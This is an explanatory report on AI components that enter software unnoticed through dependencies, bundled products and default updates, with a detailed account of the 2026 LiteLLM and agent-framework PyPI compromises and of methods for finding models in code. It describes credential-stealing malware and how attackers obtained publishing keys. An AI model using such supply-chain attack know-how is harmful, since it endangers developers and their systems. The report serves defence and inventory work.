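# Tracking AI that enters software through dependencies, bundled components and default settings

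## How AI enters software without a decision to deploy it

AI models and the programs that call them often reach working computer systems without anyone there choosing to deploy them. A software package brings them in, a product contains them, a vendor turns them on in an update, or another program installs them. Some people in the security industry call this "transitive AI". An undated glossary entry, NHI Management Group's *Transitive AI*, defines the term as AI capability that enters through third-party software, bundled components or dependencies instead of direct adoption, and adds that definitions vary between vendors. This differs from employees using a chatbot their employer has not approved, because those employees chose to use it.

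Tracking this kind of AI means finding AI components, recording them, checking the record, limiting which components can enter the software and deciding who is responsible for them. An AI component is any part of a software system that is a model, calls a model or lets a model act. How these components can enter unnoticed depends on how people put software together.

### Packages, registries and bills of materials

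Developers write only part of most programs. The rest comes as packages, which the Python Packaging User Guide defines as versioned archive files that users download and install. Public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, store and distribute packages. Hugging Face is the main registry for AI models and holds more than two million, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

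In an invented example, developers at a housing association write a program that files tenants' repair requests. To avoid writing their own code for reading e-mail, they list a package called mail-intake as something the program needs, which makes it a direct dependency. That package uses another, called text-tidy, to clean up messages, so installing mail-intake also installs text-tidy, even though the association's developers never listed it. This makes text-tidy a transitive dependency, meaning one that is installed because another dependency needs it.

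A program called a resolver works out the full set of packages to install. It starts from the developers' list, reads each package's metadata to find what else it needs, and repeats until nothing is missing. Version constraints limit its choices. For example, mail-intake might accept any release of text-tidy from 2.0 up to, but not including, 3.0. Suppose text-tidy 2.4 then adds a dependency on mini-summary, a package that contains a small language model. Release 2.4 meets the constraint, so the next fresh installation can include the model. A lock file, which fixes the exact version of every package, prevents this only until someone updates it.

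Installing software can bring in far more packages than its developers listed. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured 48 open-source projects used to build and run AI systems. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies and resolved to 11,508 transitive packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code in total. These figures indicate how much code a developer would have to read to find out whether a dependency had brought in a model, but because the sample contains only AI projects, they don't show how often ordinary software picks one up by accident.

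Packages can also carry install scripts, which are code that runs during installation. npm's documentation page *scripts* names three (preinstall, install and postinstall) and allows any kind of executable file, so a script can compile a driver, download a model or install a second program. For years npm ran the install scripts of dependencies by default. GitHub turned that default off in July 2026 with npm version 12, announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). For people who have upgraded, npm now skips scripts that a project's developers have not approved and lists the packages concerned so that the developers can review them. Developers will go on approving some scripts because, as GitHub acknowledges, several popular packages rely on them for legitimate work.

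These parts are usually recorded in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components and how they depend on one another. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, sets out what an SBOM should contain. It compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients, but a nested one, since each component may have subcomponents with subcomponents of their own. The list should include transitive dependencies but may omit files that are not code, and someone compiling it could mistake a file of learned numbers for one of these. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft warns that an AI system's SBOM may have no information about its models, weights or training data. An extended record, the AIBOM (called "SBOM for AI" in official documents), adds this information. The housing association's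 ordinary SBOM might list mini-summary with the correct name and version but not show that it contains a language model.

### Models, agents and tool servers

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast such files with scripts and settings, because a person can work out what a script or setting does by reading it but cannot do this with weights. Someone who finds a weights file on a server knows that a model is present, and perhaps which one, but must look elsewhere to learn what it does there.

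Software often calls a hosted model over the network. The model runs on a supplier's servers, so the customer has no model file to find. The only traces on the customer's side may be a client library (a package that handles the requests), an access key and some network traffic. The supplier can also replace the model without changing any installed package.

An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as one that plans, works through several steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". The wider definition is safer for an inventory. An agent that asks permission before each action is still worth recording, partly because a later change to its settings may stop it from asking.

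Agents commonly get their abilities from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic popularised the protocol from November 2024, and the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication between AI-driven services. In the NSA's example of a travel assistant, a language model turns the user's request into a structured request, a client library translates that into a protocol message, and a server matches the message to a tool, which does the work and returns the result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024), a server can offer executable functions (the tools), data for the model to read, and ready-made prompts. An MCP server need not contain a model, so a search for model files can miss it, even though a model's output may delete a file through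 it.

### Four routes

The housing association's model came in as a dependency of a dependency. Palo Alto Networks' *Dissecting Shadow AI to Illuminate Hidden Footprints in Your Workloads* describes the general pattern, in which a developer adds a Python library and AI ends up running in production with nobody tracking it. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but the mechanism it describes is ordinary dependency resolution.

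A supplier can also bundle an AI component into a finished product, and the customer may never see a list of the packages inside. A company might install a document scanner whose container image (a program packed together with everything it needs to run) includes a model for reading handwriting. According to a guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, even organisations that set out to buy an AI-enabled product have little or no insight into its underlying weights and training data. Buyers who don't know that a product contains AI are unlikely to have more insight.

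A vendor can switch on an AI feature by default in software already in use, or add one in an update, as Google did when its Chrome browser began downloading the Gemini Nano model to users' computers. *Hidden Intelligence*, from the consulting firm Crowe, also lists licensing changes as a trigger and notes that these features often escape procurement review. This is unsurprising because procurement staff review purchases rather than updates.

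Finally, another program can install AI, such as an install script or an agent with permission to run commands. For example, a tampered release of the coding tool Cline installed the agent OpenClaw on developers' machines.

The routes can combine. A vendor may bundle a product that contains a transitive dependency, leave the AI feature off, and turn it on a year later. Someone investigating afterwards may find that the files arrived long before the feature became active.

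### On disk, callable, running, able to act

"We found AI on the server" can mean several quite different things. Inventories often run together four states that call for different evidence.

| State | What it means | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| On disk | A model file, client library or agent program sits in storage | Files and package lists |
| Callable | Some path through the program's code leads to the AI component | Source code and settings |
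| Running | A process has loaded the model or is sending requests to a hosted one | Live processes and network traffic |
| Authority to act | The model's output can change something outside the model | Accounts, permissions and connected tools |

A system can skip some of these states or reach them in a different order. A hosted model can run for a customer who has no weights on disk, and an account with broad permissions may exist years before any model can use it. The housing association's case, though, happens to go through them in order.

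In January, a routine rebuild installs text-tidy 2.4 and, with it, mini-summary. The weights file is now on the association's server, but no code path in the repairs program reaches it. A scanner that reports a language model there would be right, though the only certain effect so far is that the file takes up disk space.

In March the maintainers of mail-intake publish a release with a new function that passes long messages to mini-summary. The function runs only if the "summarise" setting is on, and it is off by default. The code can now call the model, and the association could start using it by changing one line of configuration.

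The default changes to "on" in May. Staff see a two-line summary above each repair request, and some stop reading what the tenant wrote. The model is running and already influences decisions, but it cannot itself alter a record.

In July, another release of mail-intake adds an MCP server with a tool for closing duplicate requests. The tool uses the repairs program's database account, which has always been able to close requests because that is part of the program's job. When two neighbours report broken boilers on the same evening, the model misclassifies the second report as a duplicate and closes it. The database log shows the repairs program closing a request, as it has done thousands of times before.

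Nobody at the association did anything in those seven months except accept updates, and the weights file was the same in July as in January. An inventory that recorded only whether a model was present would have contained no new entries after the first.

The NSA has documented growth in authority like that in this invented case. It found that an MCP server which users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without anyone's approval, so a service once judged benign may later reach sensitive resources "without triggering any review". It also describes how the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, can receive blanket permission to act for a user, which may let its tools read and write across the user's private and public repositories when the task needed only one. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing the source code of agent programs, accordingly argues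 that a list of the components present is not enough for agents. It proposes a bill of materials that draws on an analysis of how the parts of an agent program depend on one another.

### Oversight without a moment of decision

Organisations usually oversee AI at the point of deployment. Someone writes an impact assessment stating what the system is for, whom it affects and what might go wrong. A named person approves or refuses it. Testers then try a particular version on cases that reflect the stated purpose, and the system goes live if it passes. Official guidance follows the same order. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the best practices begin with designing, developing and deploying agents, all of which an organisation does knowingly.

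All of this starts from a proposal, and in the housing association's case nobody proposed a summariser. Some years ago the association approved mail-intake as a package for reading e-mail, and that approval remained on file while the package turned into something else. Without a proposal, nobody had said what the summariser was for, so there was no way to say which of its mistakes would matter. Testers had no version to try before May. No member of staff owned the summariser, so when the summaries began to leave things out, there was no obvious person to tell.

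Duties that continue after deployment also become harder to meet. Kovrr's *When the AI Arrives Inside Software You Already Bought*, a vendor's article, points out that keeping logs for a set period, showing that people exercised oversight and documenting a system's intended purpose all require the organisation to know the system exists. The article adds that a firm's position under European rules can change without the firm deciding anything, because employees who interact with an embedded feature are using an AI system.

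The maintainers of text-tidy chose to add a model, those of mail-intake chose to turn it on, and the association chose to accept their updates. Those choices matter for the question of responsibility, but none of these people weighed the use of this model on these tenants' requests. The maintainers did not know about the tenants, and the association did not know about the model. A developer who read the lock file closely in January could have noticed one new line, with the name mini-summary and a version number, and asked about it, which would have given the association a chance to decide. When the feature came on in May, there may not have been any new package name to notice.

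AI that arrives without a decision can be harmless or useful. Model weights that no code calls may never do anything, and the association's staff might well have asked for the summaries if someone had offered them. Automatic updates also bring fixes, so an organisation that refused everything it had not individually chosen would leave known security holes open. The July failure happened because nobody at the association knew the program could now close requests on a model's judgement, and nobody had limited the database account with that in mind. In cases like this, it matters whether someone at the organisation knows what the component can do and can stop it.

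## Tracing AI packages through the dependency graph

Packages are the easiest place to start looking for AI components, because a package manager has to identify everything a program needs before installing it. This produces a dependency graph, which has a line from each package to every package it depends on. Someone who finds an AI package in the graph can follow the lines back to a package that the project's own developers listed. But the graph can change from one installation to the next, and in March 2026 an attack on a popular AI package reached thousands of machines through such a change.

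### How a resolver builds the graph

Suppose the housing association has a second program, which sends tenants a yearly letter about their rent. Its developers list three packages: rent-sheets, which reads spreadsheets; letter-maker, which lays out the letters; and post-room, which e-mails them. Installing those three results in fourteen installed packages.

```
rent-sheets
├── cell-parse
└── date-kit
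letter-maker
├── page-draw
│   └── image-core
└── proof-reader
    ├── word-list
    └── model-gateway       (calls hosted models)
        └── web-fetch
post-room
├── web-fetch               (same package as above)
└── reply-sorter
    └── tiny-classify       (contains a small model)
        └── number-grid
```

For each package, the resolver looks up the releases in the registry, discards any that the version constraint excludes and tries the newest one left. It then does the same for that release's dependencies and finishes only when no constraints conflict.

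Two of the fourteen, model-gateway and tiny-classify, are AI packages. The spelling checker proof-reader uses model-gateway to suggest politer wording, and reply-sorter uses the model in tiny-classify to recognise out-of-office messages. Nobody at the association listed either AI package. A developer who looked one level below the declared packages would have seen proof-reader and reply-sorter, whose names don't suggest a language model.

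Tracing model-gateway backwards leads to proof-reader, which requires it, and then to letter-maker, which requires proof-reader. Most package managers have a command that prints this path, which shows what the developers could change. If they deleted model-gateway by hand, the next installation would bring it back. They could instead look for an older version of proof-reader that did not need it, or replace letter-maker. They would also have to check for a second path, because an AI package would stay installed if another package still needed it. For example, replacing letter-maker would not remove web-fetch, because post-room needs it too.

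Shared packages also affect which versions the resolver can use. A Python environment holds only one version of each package, so web-fetch has to suit both model-gateway and post-room. If the newest model-gateway needs web-fetch 3.0 or later, but post-room accepts only releases below 3.0, the resolver tries an older model-gateway. Post-room, an e-mail package, has then determined which release of an AI package the association runs, and a new release of post-room could change it again. In JavaScript, npm can usually avoid the conflict by installing two versions of web-fetch in the same program, but someone checking for a bad release then has to look at both.

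### Version constraints and lock files

Suppose the registry holds releases 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 of tiny-classify, and the package's maintainers publish 1.9. Whether a fresh installation of the rent program gets 1.9 depends on the constraint that reply-sorter's maintainers wrote.

| Constraint on tiny-classify | Installed yesterday | Installed today |
|---|---|---|
| `==1.7` | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| `>=1.7,<1.9` | 1.8 | 1.8 |
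| `>=1.7,<2.0` | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| `>=1.7` | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| None | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The third row is the most likely to mislead, because an upper bound guards against only one kind of problem. By convention, maintainers raise the first number of a version when they make a change that could break other people's programs, so a bound of 2.0 keeps such changes out. It does not block a release numbered 1.9 that adds a model or contains malware.

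Library maintainers have a good reason not to use `==` everywhere. If proof-reader needed exactly web-fetch 2.3 and post-room needed exactly 2.4, no Python environment could hold both, and the association could not install its program. Loose constraints make it possible to combine packages by people who don't know of one another, but the version installed then depends partly on what maintainers publish later.

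A lock file fixes the exact version of each package in a project until someone updates the file. It should also contain a checksum for each package archive, a short fingerprint that changes if the archive does. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that `pip freeze`, a command people sometimes use to create lock files, records only names and versions, so it does not produce a proper lock file.

The protection does not extend to people who install a published library. The maintainers of proof-reader may lock model-gateway 1.7 in their own repository and run all their tests against it, but the package they publish normally carries the looser version constraint. The association's resolver uses that constraint and may install 1.8. The maintainers could truthfully report that they had tested everything they use, even though each new user got a release the maintainers had never run.

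### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one common format, according to its documentation. It contains no model of its own. Developers use it to change model suppliers without rewriting their code. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Some of these installs are for projects that never listed LiteLLM, because another package brought it in as a transitive dependency. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) mentions agent frameworks and MCP servers among the packages that can do this.

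On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases on PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both releases searched for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and sent what they found to the attackers. They also tried to spread through any Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together) they reached. GitLab's formal advisory, *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), identifies 1.82.6 as the last clean release.

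The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that works as a server. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, including during the installation itself. Checking whether any code path reaches a component makes sense for ordinary AI components, but it couldn't rule out harm from 1.82.8, because that package could do damage before any program called it.

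LiteLLM 1.82.8 was installed on the laptop of an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI research product, six minutes after its release. The engineer's account, *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* (2026), describes how Cursor, an AI code editor open on the laptop, automatically loaded an MCP server that the company had written and mostly stopped using. Cursor loaded the server through uvx, a tool that downloads a Python program and its dependencies and then runs the program. The server depended on LiteLLM and had no constraint to keep out the newest release, so at 10:58 uvx installed 77 packages, including 1.82.8.

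A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. The malware ran every time Python started, and it started a new Python process each time it ran. The processes multiplied to about 11,000, and the laptop froze. At 11:09 the engineer forced the laptop to restart, two minutes after the malware had begun installing a program that would have kept it on the machine. The file for that program was still empty. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that without the mistake the attack would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

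FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first concluded that the runaway processes were its own and that there was no malware. The engineer doubted this and kept asking. At 11:40 they found the malware in the cache where uvx keeps downloaded packages. At 11:58 a fresh download in an isolated container confirmed that PyPI was still distributing it, and the engineer wrote to PyPI's security team. Later that day the engineer reopened Cursor and triggered the malicious package a second time, because deleting the files had not changed the editor's settings, which still led to the old server and through it to LiteLLM.

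FutureSearch deliberately uses LiteLLM to reach models from many suppliers, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The project on the engineer's laptop had version 1.70.4, under a constraint that excluded 1.77.3 and later versions, and the attack did not affect that copy. Unexpectedly, a second copy could be installed on the same machine through a server that hardly anyone used, in whatever version was newest that morning.

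This case is more useful for tracing than one involving an unknown package, because an inventory of the company's projects could have listed LiteLLM correctly, at a safe version, and still missed the harmful copy. The first check LiteLLM recommends, `pip show litellm`, has the same weakness, since it reports on one Python environment at a time. In the engineer's project, it would have returned 1.70.4.

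The attackers got into LiteLLM through a dependency as well. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system ran without locking it to a specific version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and because every step of the build shared the same environment, the scanner could read the credentials LiteLLM used to publish its releases. The attackers used those credentials to upload directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container, was unaffected because its developers had locked every package inside it to a specific version.

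### How long the bad releases were available

Published accounts differ on how long PyPI offered the two releases. The maintainers put it at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) gives 46 minutes, ending with a quarantine at 11:25. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours.

The two short figures cannot be right, because FutureSearch's own engineer downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI, which took the releases down and has the logs, gives the time from upload as 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes to the quarantine. Counting from 10:39, that puts the first report at 11:58, the same minute the engineer wrote to PyPI, and the quarantine at about 13:11. Since two independent records agree on the time of the first report, 2 hours 32 minutes is the figure to use.

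The maintainers' advice covers a longer period than their estimate. LiteLLM asks anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. Dholakia and Jaff say the company and PyPI had deleted both releases by 16:00. The longer window is safer for anyone investigating their own machines, because many organisations keep copies of packages on their own servers, which can continue to supply a release after PyPI has withdrawn it.

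### Who was open to the attack

FutureSearch then checked all 2,337 PyPI packages that name LiteLLM as a dependency to see whether their version constraints would have let a resolver choose 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, credits the work to Daniel Hnyk. The analysis used the constraints in force at the time of the attack, before any maintainers had tightened them (FutureSearch, *Have you been pwned?*, 2026).

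| Constraint on LiteLLM | Packages | Share | Open to the bad releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only, such as `>=1.80` | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Upper bound too high to exclude them, such as `<2.0` | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| None | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Exact safe version, such as `==1.80.0` | 209 | 9% | No |
| Upper bound that excludes them, such as `<1.82` | 74 | 3% | No |

In total, 2,054 packages (88%) were open to the attack and 283 were not. Of the 457 packages with an upper bound, only 74 had one low enough to protect them, as the convention about version numbers would suggest. Maintainers were guarding against a LiteLLM 2.0 that might break their code and had no reason in advance to suspect 1.82.

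The 88% describes constraints, not the share of packages that passed the malware on. Packages that nobody installed that morning did no harm. Even with an open constraint, the resolver may pick an older release because another package in the same program requires it. FutureSearch also points out that a lock file made before the attack kept a project safe whatever its constraints allowed.

The analysis also covers only direct dependents, so the 2,337 excludes a package that depends on LiteLLM through an agent framework. Counting such packages would require checking the version constraints along each path, because they combine. If the framework allows any recent LiteLLM, every package that accepts the framework's current release is open to the attack, but if it fixes an exact safe version, its dependents are protected on that path, however loose their own constraints are. One constraint in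 a popular framework can therefore matter more than the same constraint in a thousand obscure packages, but a package count weights every package equally.

### Downloads and victims

FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two releases in the 46 minutes it covered, 32,464 of 1.82.8 and 14,532 of 1.82.7. This count is partial because the releases were available for more than three times as long. PyPI reports more than 119,000 downloads for the whole period.

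PyPI also compared the downloads with the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that between 40% and 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. That is far below FutureSearch's 88%, which is a share of packages rather than installations. Automated systems that rebuild the same program from a lock file many times a day add many installations but no packages. FutureSearch's data fit this explanation, since downloads of safe versions came disproportionately from uv, a package manager whose users often have lock files, while downloads of the malicious versions came more from pip.

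Neither download figure measures the number of victims. FutureSearch treats the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as 23,142 environments in which the malware ran, but the logs are not enough to establish that. One build system may download a package dozens of times in an hour. Some people also download a package to examine it without running it, as the FutureSearch engineer did at 11:58. Many programs that installed 1.82.7 would never have loaded the part containing the malware. The figures can also be too low, because one download to an organisation's own package server may supply hundreds of machines.

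The largest published estimate came in August from the security company CloudSEK, which put the damage at 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). CloudSEK calls these figures reconstructed exposure and says they need independent verification. The number of pipelines is also over three times the number of downloads that PyPI recorded, so most of them cannot have fetched the bad releases directly from PyPI on 24 March, although some may have received them from a cache. The figure may be a fair estimate of how many pipelines could have installed LiteLLM, but it is a poor guide to how many lost credentials.

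### The attacks that followed

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, although it had tightened its release process after March. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC and that PyPI froze it by 13:23. The cause was a key that the company had accidentally exposed in May and failed to revoke. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

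Two checks that could have helped in March would not have helped in October. The March releases had no matching versions on LiteLLM's GitHub page, which helped the FutureSearch engineer recognise them as false. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own system built, signed and published the malicious version in October, so a signature check would have passed. The official Docker images, which were safe in March, also contained the malware in October. A lock file from the day before, or a rule against installing releases less than a few days old, would have kept the malware out both times.

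Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, had a similar compromise. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that attackers published versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of the package agent-framework on 17 November 2026. Like LiteLLM 1.82.8, these versions stole credentials whenever Python started. They especially targeted credentials for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and for two systems that build software automatically. Anyone with a version constraint such as `>=1.26` could have received them between 20:35 UTC and roughly 21:20, by which time they were gone from PyPI.

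Aikido, which sells tools for detecting such attacks, reports about 190,000 downloads of the package a month and warns that "even a 45-minute window adds up". That rate gives about 200 downloads in 45 minutes across all versions, whereas LiteLLM gets roughly 1,700 a minute, so the November attack was probably much smaller. The target still matters because agent-framework is a meta-package, which exists mainly to install other packages. When developers list a meta-package as a dependency, its maintainers can change which packages it installs.

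### How far one package can reach

Across ten package ecosystems, one declared dependency typically brought in eight to ten transitive packages, according to 2025 work by Arafat cited in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), a paper about Python libraries that have no dependencies. The ratio was much lower in the 48 AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, at about two and a half transitive packages for each direct one.

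The two results are compatible. Arafat's figure is for a single declared dependency, while the AI projects declared 97 packages each on average, and packages in the same project often share dependencies. In the rent program, for example, letter-maker and post-room both bring in web-fetch, which the program installs once. Multiplying a large project's declared packages by eight or ten would probably give far too high a total. The estimate would be closer for a small program with three or four declared packages.

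Well before AI packages became common, researchers had noticed how widely a problem in one package can spread. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* summarises a 2019 study of npm that found a dependency graph so dense that one compromised package could affect thousands of others. The best-known example is Log4j, a Java logging package. When a severe vulnerability in it became public in December 2021, many organisations did not know whether they used Log4j, because it had come in with other software. They had to search for it while attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability.

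A 2024 study of Python packages, which the same paper cites, found that programs never run a substantial part of the package code they import, and that the unused parts contain a disproportionate share of security vulnerabilities. An AI package deep in the graph may well be part of that unused code. The association's letter-maker might call proof-reader only to check spelling, in which case model-gateway would be installed on the server but never send a letter to anyone's model. The graph shows that proof-reader needs model-gateway in order to install, but not whether the rent program uses it.

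The most concrete figure for AI packages is LiteLLM's 2,337 direct dependents, which is a minimum for one package in one registry. It excludes indirect dependents and the private programs that companies never publish. Many of the programs that matter most to an organisation are private, and a search of PyPI will not find them, so the organisation has to examine the dependency graphs of its own projects.

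### Why SBOM generators disagree

Few people draw up an SBOM by hand. They run a generator, a program that examines a project and writes the list, and different generators can return different lists for the same project. The main reason is that they examine different things. For the rent program, four reasonable approaches might give these results:

| What the generator examines | Packages listed | What goes wrong |
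|---|---|---|
| The developers' own list | 3 | Both AI packages are missing |
| The lock file | 17 | Three packages are there only for testing |
| The installed environment | 15 | The extra one is the installer itself |
| A fresh resolution on the day of the scan | 14 | The versions may differ from those in use |

The first approach is the worst for finding AI because it omits exactly the packages that nobody chose. Its output can still look like a complete SBOM, with correct names and versions in a valid format. A reader who sees three entries can't easily tell whether the program has only three packages or the generator stopped early.

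The fourth approach causes a subtler error because the SBOM describes what a new installation would contain, which may differ from what the program was built with. Suppose an automated system built a program at noon on 24 March, during the LiteLLM attack, and installed the malicious version 1.82.8. The next day, a generator resolves the same list of packages again. PyPI has deleted the two malicious releases, so the resolver picks 1.82.6, and the SBOM lists a clean version for a program built with a malicious one.

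Smaller differences come from the packages themselves. Some dependencies apply only on Windows, so a generator running on Linux may leave them out. Others are optional. The maintainers of proof-reader could offer model-gateway as an extra that users request during installation, and a generator that ignored such requests would miss it. PyPI treats `web-fetch` and `web_fetch` as the same package, but a tool that compares the names as plain text will count it twice.

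Two generators with the same total may therefore still list different packages, and matching lists are weak evidence if both generators read the same file. A better test is to run a generator on a project with known contents, including an AI package two or three levels down, and see whether that package appears in the output. For the project in use, the best record is made during the build, from the environment the build produced. Build machines often exist for only a few minutes, and afterwards there may be little else to examine. After the March attack, LiteLLM published a community member's scripts for searching past build logs for the two bad version numbers, but these could help only organisations that had kept the logs.

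Even a perfect list of a program's packages can fail to show that it uses AI. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of them was mistralai, the client library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM could reassure its users because it does not install mistralai and instead sends requests to Mistral's models with a general-purpose web library. For the same reason, a search of the dependency graph for mistralai would miss a program that calls Mistral's models through LiteLLM.

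## Finding models and agents that no package list names

A list of every package in a program can be complete and still leave out the AI, because models and agents do not have to arrive as packages. Suppose the housing association writes a third program, which reads tenants' letters and drafts replies. Its developers list three packages: transformers, a widely used library for running models; torch, which does the arithmetic; and requests, which sends web requests. The program begins like this:

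```python
import json, requests
from transformers import pipeline

settings = json.load(open("settings.json"))
letter = open("letter.txt").read()

mood  = pipeline("sentiment-analysis")
topic = pipeline("text-classification", model=settings["topic_model"])
draft = requests.post(settings["drafting_url"], json={"text": letter})
```

The last three lines may use three different models, and the package list names none of them. In the line for `mood`, the developers specify a task but no model, so the transformers library downloads its default model the first time the program runs. Snyk's *AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM) for Python Developers*, a vendor's guide, gives the same call as an example of an undocumented dependency. The library's code sets the default, so upgrading transformers could change the model without any change to the association's program.

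The line for `topic` takes the model's name from a settings file, which someone can edit on the server. The line for `draft` sends the letter to a web address, and the code doesn't show whether a hosted language model or an ordinary program that fills in a template answers.

### Where AI sits outside the package list

The program downloads the weights for `mood` and `topic` when it first runs and keeps them in a cache folder. A list made during the build works well for packages but misses these weights, which haven't been downloaded yet. Developers can also copy a weights file straight into an app or a container, alongside the images and fonts, so no package manager has a record of it.

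Calling a hosted model, as LiteLLM does with Mistral's, takes only a general-purpose web library, and almost every program has one.

Other AI runs on developers' machines and never becomes part of the product. A coding agent may come as an extension that the editor installs from its own marketplace. Agents also read configuration files, which specify the instructions to follow, the MCP servers to start and the actions agents may take without asking. An entry such as `npx -y @scope/server` downloads a package and runs it when the agent starts, so a settings file can bring in software that is missing from the project's dependency graph.

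Each detection method covers some of these places and is blind to others.

| Method | Weights fetched at first use | Weights copied into an app or container | Hosted model called by web request | Editor extension | Agent or MCP configuration file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching source code | Finds the call, often not the model's name | Finds code that opens the file | Only if the address is in the code | No | Only if developers commit the file |
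| Inventorying developer machines | Finds the cache on those machines | Only in folders it searches | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recognising model files | Only after the download | Yes, unless disguised or encrypted | No | Only if it contains weights | No |
| Analysing compiled programs | Finds the call if names are readable | Yes | Only if the address is readable | Possible, one extension at a time | No |
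| Watching network traffic | Only during the download | No | Shows the destination, rarely the model | When it contacts a hosted model | No |
| Recording at run time | Yes, when the model loads | Yes, when the model loads | Shows the connection | Only if the recorder covers the editor | Shows only the programs it starts |

### Searching source code

A search for models in source code usually looks for a signature, which combines the import of a library, such as transformers, with a function that loads a model, such as `from_pretrained()`. A text search first finds candidate files. A second program then parses the code, discards matches that are not real calls, and reads the model's name from the call if the call includes it.

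It is often hard to tell which model a piece of code loads. *PeaTMOSS* (2024), an early large dataset, found model-loading calls in 28,575 GitHub repositories but could match them to particular models in only 15,129 (53%).

Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, traced model names by hand through variables, settings files and command-line options in 401 popular applications from the PeaTMOSS repositories, using the versions of February 2024. In 236 of them (59%), the models' names appeared only in the source code. Another 80 mentioned some of their models in documentation or configuration files, and 85 (21%) listed them all. 47 projects (12%) fixed the version of a model, so for most of the others, even a correct name would not identify which weights a new installation received. Projects with several models were the least likely to list them all (13.5%). All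 401 projects were already known to load models, so the figures do not show how common undeclared models are in ordinary software.

Plain text search also raises false alarms. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 signatures for 26 Python libraries from Hugging Face's documentation. They searched GitHub for these signatures in mid-2025 and found 730,891 files in 239,586 repositories. One of the researchers read a sample of 383 files and found that 73 (19%) were false alarms. Some matches were inside comments, and others were unrelated functions with the same name, such as `load()` from a package for reading JSON. The rest were demonstrations or files copied from other people's packages.

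The team wrote rules to exclude all four kinds. Compared with the PeaTMOSS method, the rules cut false alarms by 52% and found 64% more of the relevant files. However, the team measured this on the same 383 files it had derived the rules from, so the improvement is probably smaller elsewhere. Every file in the sample had also matched a signature, so the test could not reveal models that programs load in other ways.

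Whether a match counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the search. These researchers wanted to know which models developers had chosen, so a loading call inside a copied third-party package was a false alarm. Someone looking for AI that nobody decided to add should keep those matches. Demonstration code is easier to exclude. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) found that 1,209 of 2,928 machine-learning systems loaded models from public registries, and that 80 systems did so only in demonstration folders.

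After filtering, Banyongrakkul and colleagues had 4,067 repositories that used 3,018 different models. In the projects with regular releases, developers changed models between one release and the next in 406 of 2,814 cases, about a third as often as they changed libraries. Most changes were additions. Since old models tend to stay, a search of only recent code changes will miss many of them.

Even when a scanner names a model correctly, the software may not be using that model. Snyk ran its own scanner on OpenHands, an agent framework, and it listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Cohere. A given installation may call only one of those, or a different model that someone entered in the settings. Snyk does not report how often its scanner is wrong.

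### Agent configuration files and developers' machines

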